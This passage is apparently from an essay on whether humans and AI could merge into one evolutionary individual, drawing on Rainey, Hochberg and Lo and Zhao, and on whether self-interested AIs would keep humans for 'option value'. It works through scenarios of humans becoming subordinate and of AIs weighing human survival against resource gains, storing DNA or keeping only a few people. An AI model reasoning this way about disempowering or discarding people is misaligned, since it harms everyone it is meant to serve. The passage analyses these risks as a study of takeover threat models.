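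Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a simple rule could start such a transition. Every child would get an AI device with the contents of the parents' devices copied onto it. The pairs of person and AI would then differ, resemble their parents' pairs and leave different numbers of children, which meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. An AI that made its user less likely to have children would leave fewer copies of itself.

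Rainey illustrates the principle with bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The green ones grew faster. His colleagues put mixtures of the two in 60 small wells, and every 48 hours they used samples from half the wells to start the next 60. When they chose the wells at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both kinds survived.

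Selection between groups can therefore protect a weaker competitor within them. But the experimenters had to throw away half the wells every two days to achieve this. Rainey expects the partners in such a system to evolve ways of staying together without outside help. Theoretical work supports him, but this experiment didn't show it.

Families would also have to keep the AIs they inherit. Rainey notes that people and their gut bacteria would evolve as a unit if babies got bacteria only from their mothers. Getting bacteria from other people breaks that link, and replacing an inherited AI with the latest model would too. AIs change much faster than human generations turn over, so competition among AIs could easily outweigh selection between families. Rainey also worries that a government or religious group could use compulsory devices to steer people's behaviour.

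Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence could lead to a merger without such a rule. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they point out that AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, and that people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would supply reproduction and energy, while AI would handle information. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier evolutionary transitions took some autonomy from the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of life.

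That stability was a property of the whole, and it may do little to protect the parts. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) is more pessimistic about what people would become. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to its nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could likewise end up in an "essential but subordinate role", and that having created AI would not protect them.

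He also describes a merger through companies. If an AI held a company's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy it to start similar companies with new staff. Competition would favour the combinations that spread best, and companies would keep people who complied with the AI's decisions. This could happen much faster than a merger through families, because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up.

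Lo and Zhao suggest one reason people might lose the ability to leave such a partnership. In their model, people can keep the skills to manage without AI, but doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The share of people that natural selection favours keeping those skills equals the probability of a serious AI breakdown in a human generation divided by the size of the disadvantage. This share falls as AI becomes more reliable. If the probability is 5 per cent and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, only about one person in six keeps the skills.

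### Is a merger coexistence?

In a complete merger, one species would absorb the other, which ecologists would not call coexistence. Mitochondria, for example, are extremely numerous, but they can't leave their cells and live as free bacteria again.

Partial mergers are harder to classify. Someone who relies on an AI every day but could live and have children without it still belongs to an independent human population. Coexistence ends somewhere between this kind of reliance and full dependence, and people might pass that point without noticing. One test would be whether a community that gave up its AIs could feed itself and raise the next generation.

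Even a merger that failed the test might be better than extinction. People could continue to have experiences and perhaps live well, which matters more to them than whether biologists would count humans and AIs as one population or two. But people, unlike mitochondria, would lose things they care about by being subordinate. A merger also might not include everybody, and anyone outside it would need some other protection against a rival with the abilities of both humans and AIs.

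### Keeping humans just in case

Some optimists argue that AIs might keep people they no longer need, because people could prove useful later. Extinction is permanent, and a cautious AI would know that it couldn't predict all its future needs. People may have skills, memories or ways of thinking whose value isn't obvious yet. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

An AI that considered only its own advantage would keep people if

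qV > C,

where q is the probability that they become useful, V is what they would then be worth to it, and C is the cost of keeping them. Greenblatt's guess that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of AIs' eventual resources makes C look very small. Even a tiny chance of a large benefit might then be enough.

But the AI has to compare that benefit with what it could gain by using the resources now. If it could increase its resources by 17 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away would be worth only about 1/2,600 as much as the same benefit today. If there were many AIs, each might also leave it to the others to give up resources. And as AIs became more capable, there would probably be fewer things that only people could do, so q would fall.

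Ethiopian wolves rarely attack young gelada monkeys, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents when they hunt among the herds. That benefit is immediate. People have a much worse record of sparing species that are only possibly useful. They keep clearing rainforest even though they know its plants may contain undiscovered medicines.

The argument also gives an AI little reason to keep eight billion people, or to let the ones it keeps run their own affairs. It could store human DNA and records, or keep a small group of people alive. People eradicated smallpox by 1980 but kept the virus for possible research. The official stocks are in freezers at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.
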